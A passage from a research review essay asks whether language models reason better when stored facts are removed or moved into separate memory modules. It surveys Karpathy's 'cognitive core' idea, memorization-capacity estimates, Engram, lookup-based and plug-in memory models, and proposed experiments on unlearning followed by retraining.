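A decisive experiment would combine LACUNA's planted data with a direct test of reasoning. Researchers could take a model that reasons well and teach it facts about an invented country, such as its laws, prices and family relationships, storing them in known weights. They would train a second copy of the original model on the same ordinary text without those facts.

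They would then apply one unlearning method in three ways: to the weights that store the facts, to an equally large random set of other weights, and to the whole model. Each edited model would face three kinds of test:

- questions about the country without a source, with written answers and a check for leaks in the reasoning;
- problems about the country that supply every necessary fact in the prompt and take from one to ten steps;
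- further training on a few of the facts, to see whether the others return and whether the model relearns them faster than the twin learns them for the first time.

If unlearning erased the facts but spared reasoning, the edited model would do no better than the twin without a source, relearn the facts no faster than the twin, and solve the supplied-fact problems as well as before. If an edit confined to the right weights left the model unable to solve those problems, the method would have damaged reasoning about the subject along with the facts. If editing the wrong weights gave equally good results on all three tests, finding where a fact is stored would matter much less than LACUNA suggests.

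## Whether models reason better with fewer stored facts

The unlearning experiments tested whether a model can lose knowledge without losing its ability to reason. Some researchers also hope that a model would reason better with less knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argued for this idea in an October 2025 interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

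Karpathy says that training on internet text has two unrelated effects. The network picks up knowledge, and it becomes intelligent by forming general algorithms, such as those that let it learn from examples in a prompt. He suspects that the knowledge is "holding back the neural networks" because they rely on it too much. He wants researchers to remove some of it and keep what he calls the cognitive core, which would retain problem-solving strategies and look up facts as needed. He guesses that a very good core could have as few as a billion weights. It would still need some basic knowledge, because having to look up everything would keep interrupting its thinking.

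Three mechanisms could make this work:

- **Freed capacity.** Weights that no longer store facts could store skills. This requires further training, because deleting a fact does not teach the model anything.
- **Less interference.** Stored content might disturb the calculation of an answer, in which case deleting it could help immediately. It might also disturb the learning of skills, in which case the benefit would appear only during training.
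- **Less reliance on recall.** A model that cannot remember the answer to a similar problem has to work out the one in the prompt. This would help mainly where recall gives the wrong answer.

### How much room facts take up

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training transformers on random strings, which follow no rule that a model could learn instead. They counted how many bits of information the trained model saves someone who wants to write down the data:

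$$\text{bits memorized}=\text{bits in the data}+\log_2 p(\text{data}\mid\text{model})$$

A string of 64 random bits contains 64 bits of information. If the model gives the whole string a probability of 1/16, the base-2 logarithm is −4, so the model has memorized 64 − 4 = 60 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the total number of memorized bits leveled off at about 3.6 per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies instead. Their models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues got a lower estimate of 0.5 to 1 bit in experiments on random bit sequences.

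These rates make it possible to estimate how much room a collection of facts needs. Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has one of 67,200 birth dates, which takes log₂(67,200) = 16 bits. The birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits, not counting the name. Ten million biographies therefore contain about 476 million bits. In a model with 1 billion weights, the size Karpathy suggests for the core, they would take up the following share:

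| Estimate | Bits per weight | Weights needed | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 132 million | 13% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 238 million | 24% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 476 million | 48% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, lower figure | 0.5 | 952 million | 95% |

In a model with 7 billion weights, the same biographies would take up 2 to 14 percent of capacity, so freeing that capacity should matter most in small models. But this is a calculation about information, and it does not mean that a quarter of the weights only store biographies. If the same weights also serve other purposes, deleting the facts frees less usable capacity.

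Allen-Zhu and Li also showed that junk in the training text can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When seven eighths of the text was junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact was still presented 100 times. With 1,000 presentations, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. The token adds no storage space, so much of the loss must have come from how training used the space available. The experiment measured competition between facts, and competition between facts and reasoning may be weaker.

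More free capacity could make a model reason less. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorized until their capacity was full and began to generalize once the data exceeded it. Karpathy similarly argues that people's poor memory forces them to look for patterns. If an engineer deleted facts and retrained the model on the same text, the model might therefore just memorize them again.

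### A table of common phrases

Another approach is to give a model a separate place for fixed content from the start. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each position in the text, it does the following:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
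2. A fixed formula turns each group into eight row numbers, and the module reads those rows from large tables. Training sets the numbers in the tables, just as it sets other weights.
3. The module compares the retrieved numbers with the model's current internal signal and calculates a gate between 0 and 1. The gate should be close to 0 when the entry doesn't fit the context.
4. It multiplies the retrieved numbers by the gate and adds the result to the signal.

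The phrase "Princess of Wales", for example, can be used to look up information about the title directly, whereas an ordinary model first has to combine the separate words over several layers.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Both had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them for each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, to make room for 5.7 billion weights of tables. A third model also had 55 selectable experts per layer, but its tables had 18.5 billion weights.

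| Test | No Engram | Engram | Engram, larger tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts, many of them rare) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

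Engram is the best evidence that a separate memory can improve reasoning at equal size and compute. It improved results on reasoning puzzles more than on either test of facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which are freed from assembling familiar phrases. The signals in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it.

However, the Engram model recalled slightly more facts, not fewer, and tripling the size of its tables did not generally harm reasoning. The result therefore supports moving fixed content into lookup tables, but not the claim that a model reasons better when it knows less. In smaller models, the tables helped most when they held 20 to 25 percent of the weights that are inactive for any one token. At about 60 percent, the advantage over a model without tables had disappeared.

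When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the finished model, it kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension. The main network evidently relied on the tables for facts. They focused on factual recall and reading comprehension because the model had never trained without the tables, which makes results on more complex tasks hard to interpret. So the test doesn't show how much the model's reasoning depended on the stored content.

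### Training a model to look facts up

Engram's tables contain numbers that people cannot read. Limited memory language models instead keep facts as text in a database. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced the original version, in which the model writes a query naming an entity and a relation, such as a person and a birthplace. The system inserts the database's answer into the text, and the model continues from there.

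Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written query with the model's internal signal. (The first author is not the Feldman who developed the theory of rare examples.) Suppose a training document states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. An automatic annotator marks "Warsaw" as a fact, and training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t\notin M}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where M contains the positions of the marked facts. The model learns to output a lookup marker at the right point, but training does not reward it for predicting "Warsaw". A further part of the loss teaches it to match each lookup with a question about the missing fact. When the finished model outputs the marker, the system finds the closest of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia and inserts its text.

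This comes closer than Engram to testing a model with fewer stored facts, because training discourages the model from memorizing them. Feldman and colleagues trained lookup models with 135 million and 360 million weights and compared them with ordinary models of the same size. The lookup models predicted encyclopedia text better, and the larger one also did better than an existing model of its size trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the larger model scored similarly to GPT-4o-mini.

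However, the lookup models scored only about as well as ordinary ones on tests of general language understanding. If models readily used freed capacity for other skills, those scores should have risen too. This is only weak evidence against Karpathy's hypothesis, because models this small can do little multistep reasoning, and the lookup models may still have memorized facts that the annotator missed.

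### Memories that attach to a small model

In the Apple study *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues divide knowledge by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each group can have its own block of weights. For a given question, the system works down the levels, choosing the closest group at each one, then fetches those groups' blocks and uses them to widen the MLP layers of a small "anchor" model.

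Fetching about 10 percent more weights raised the average score on tasks that need specific knowledge from 34.1 to 40.3 percent for an anchor model with 160 million weights, and from 40.9 to 45.9 percent for one with 410 million. The gains were largest for rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion weights improved from 17 to 83 percent accuracy when asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text.

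Pouransari and colleagues explain this through interference, much as Ghosal and colleagues explain memorization sinks. A block at the deepest level changes only when the model trains on closely related documents, so the separation protects facts from other text. For Karpathy's hypothesis to hold, the separation would have to protect reasoning from facts. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future research, and in many of their experiments the anchor was frozen and could not have improved.

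Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, attach a second transformer as a memory. They train it to imitate a search system that finds similar passages in the training text and checks which token came next. The base model and the memory read the same prompt, and the system averages their predictions:

$$p_{\text{final}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

If the base model gives the correct token a probability of 20 percent, the memory gives it 80 percent and α is 0.3, the combined probability is 38 percent. Wei and colleagues compared a base and a memory of 1.4 billion weights each with a single model of 2.8 billion:

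| Test | 1.4 billion alone | With a 1.4-billion memory | 2.8 billion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8.5% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining facts) | 16.9% | 22.6% | 19.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 27.4% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 22.4% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Average of 17 tests | 32.8% | 34.4% | 33.9% |

The memory mainly helped with facts. The logic scores are uninformative because LogiQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The base model was frozen, so adding the memory could not have freed any of the model's capacity.

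Wei and colleagues matched the pair and the single model in total weights and training budget, but that budget excludes building the search system, which relied on the internal signals of a model with 6.9 billion weights. In their most striking result, a base of 410 million weights with a memory of 6.9 billion scored 37.34 percent, slightly above the 37.24 percent of a 12-billion-weight model. But the memory was initially a complete language model that scored 36.30 percent on its own, so the result is poor evidence that a small reasoning model needs only a large store of facts.

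A plug-in memory can also increase verbatim recitation. Given the first eight tokens of an answer from its biology training data, a memory with 1.7 billion weights reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

### Small models that reason well and recall little

If facts and reasoning competed strongly for room in a model's weights, models that became better at reasoning without growing should have lost facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides a way to check this. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. A tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to a model's score.

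Li then compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for size. Factual scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among the 30 models with published results. Li argues that this is because better training can fit skills into fewer weights but cannot reduce the number needed to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a student competition began.

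Reasoning therefore improved without any visible loss of facts, so developers did not get these gains by making their models know less. This counts against a strict trade-off between reasoning and stored facts, although the models differed in their training data and the developers reported the GPQA scores themselves.

A model can still be much better at mathematics than at recalling facts. Before pruning, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88 percent on GSM8K but only 26 percent on open factual questions. The larger Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues pruned also started with a strong AIME score but could answer almost none of the MuSiQue questions. Their Llama model was almost as good at mathematics and recalled far more facts.

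A model can therefore be good at mathematics and poor at recall, but the two need not go together. Zhang's two models also differ in size and original training data, so neither the gap within each model nor the difference between them shows a trade-off between reasoning and recall. To measure such a trade-off, researchers would have to train models of equal size with equal compute, keep the amount of reasoning text constant and vary only the number of distinct facts in the remaining text.

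### Adding a memory is different from removing one

Engram gives a model an extra way to retrieve content, the Apple and plug-in memories increase what it can recall, and lookup models avoid learning many facts. None of these experiments removes facts that a model has already learned.

The curvature edit removes stored content, and Goodfire cites Karpathy's hypothesis as one of the questions behind it. But the edited language model mostly kept its logic scores and did not clearly improve on them, and it lost arithmetic along with facts. Deletion helped most clearly in the image classifier that lost its wrong labels and the small transformer that recovered some in-context learning. In both cases, the deleted content had been producing wrong answers. But most stored facts are true, and according to Feldman's long-tail argument, models need some of them for rare cases.

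A little evidence suggests that storing true facts can interfere with a model's reasoning. One of the models that Jin and colleagues pruned became more accurate on questions where the supplied text contradicted a real fact. This fits the idea that weaker recall makes a model rely more on its prompt. But the questions only required finding the answer in the text, and the pruning did not target facts.

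### Remove the facts, then retrain

The missing experiment would combine removal with further training. Researchers would start with three copies of a model that already reasons well:

- From one copy, they would remove a large body of facts, then train it on reasoning problems that do not mention those facts.
- They would leave another copy intact and give it the same training, plus extra training equal to the compute that the removal required.
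- From the last copy, they would remove randomly chosen weight directions until its perplexity had risen as much as the first copy's, then give it the same training as the first.

Testing whether freed capacity helps reasoning would require removing a very large body of facts. The LACUNA experiment planted details about 1,200 invented people, which would be too few. Even at 100 bits per person, and 2 bits per weight, these details would take up only about 60,000 weights, or 0.006 percent of a model with 1 billion weights. The ten million biographies in the earlier estimate would be more suitable.

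The researchers would test each copy immediately after the edit and again after the further training. They would use new reasoning problems that include all the necessary facts and vary in the number of steps. Some problems would contradict real facts, to show whether the model had stopped relying on recall. The researchers would also ask closed-book questions to check whether the deleted facts had returned.

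An immediate gain on all the problems would suggest less interference, while a gain only on the contradictory ones would suggest less reliance on recall. If the copy without the facts improved faster than both other copies during further training, the most likely explanation would be freed capacity, though less interference with learning could have the same effect. If the intact copy did just as well, removing the facts would not have made the model a better reasoner, though the model without them might still take less compute to run once engineers had shrunk it.
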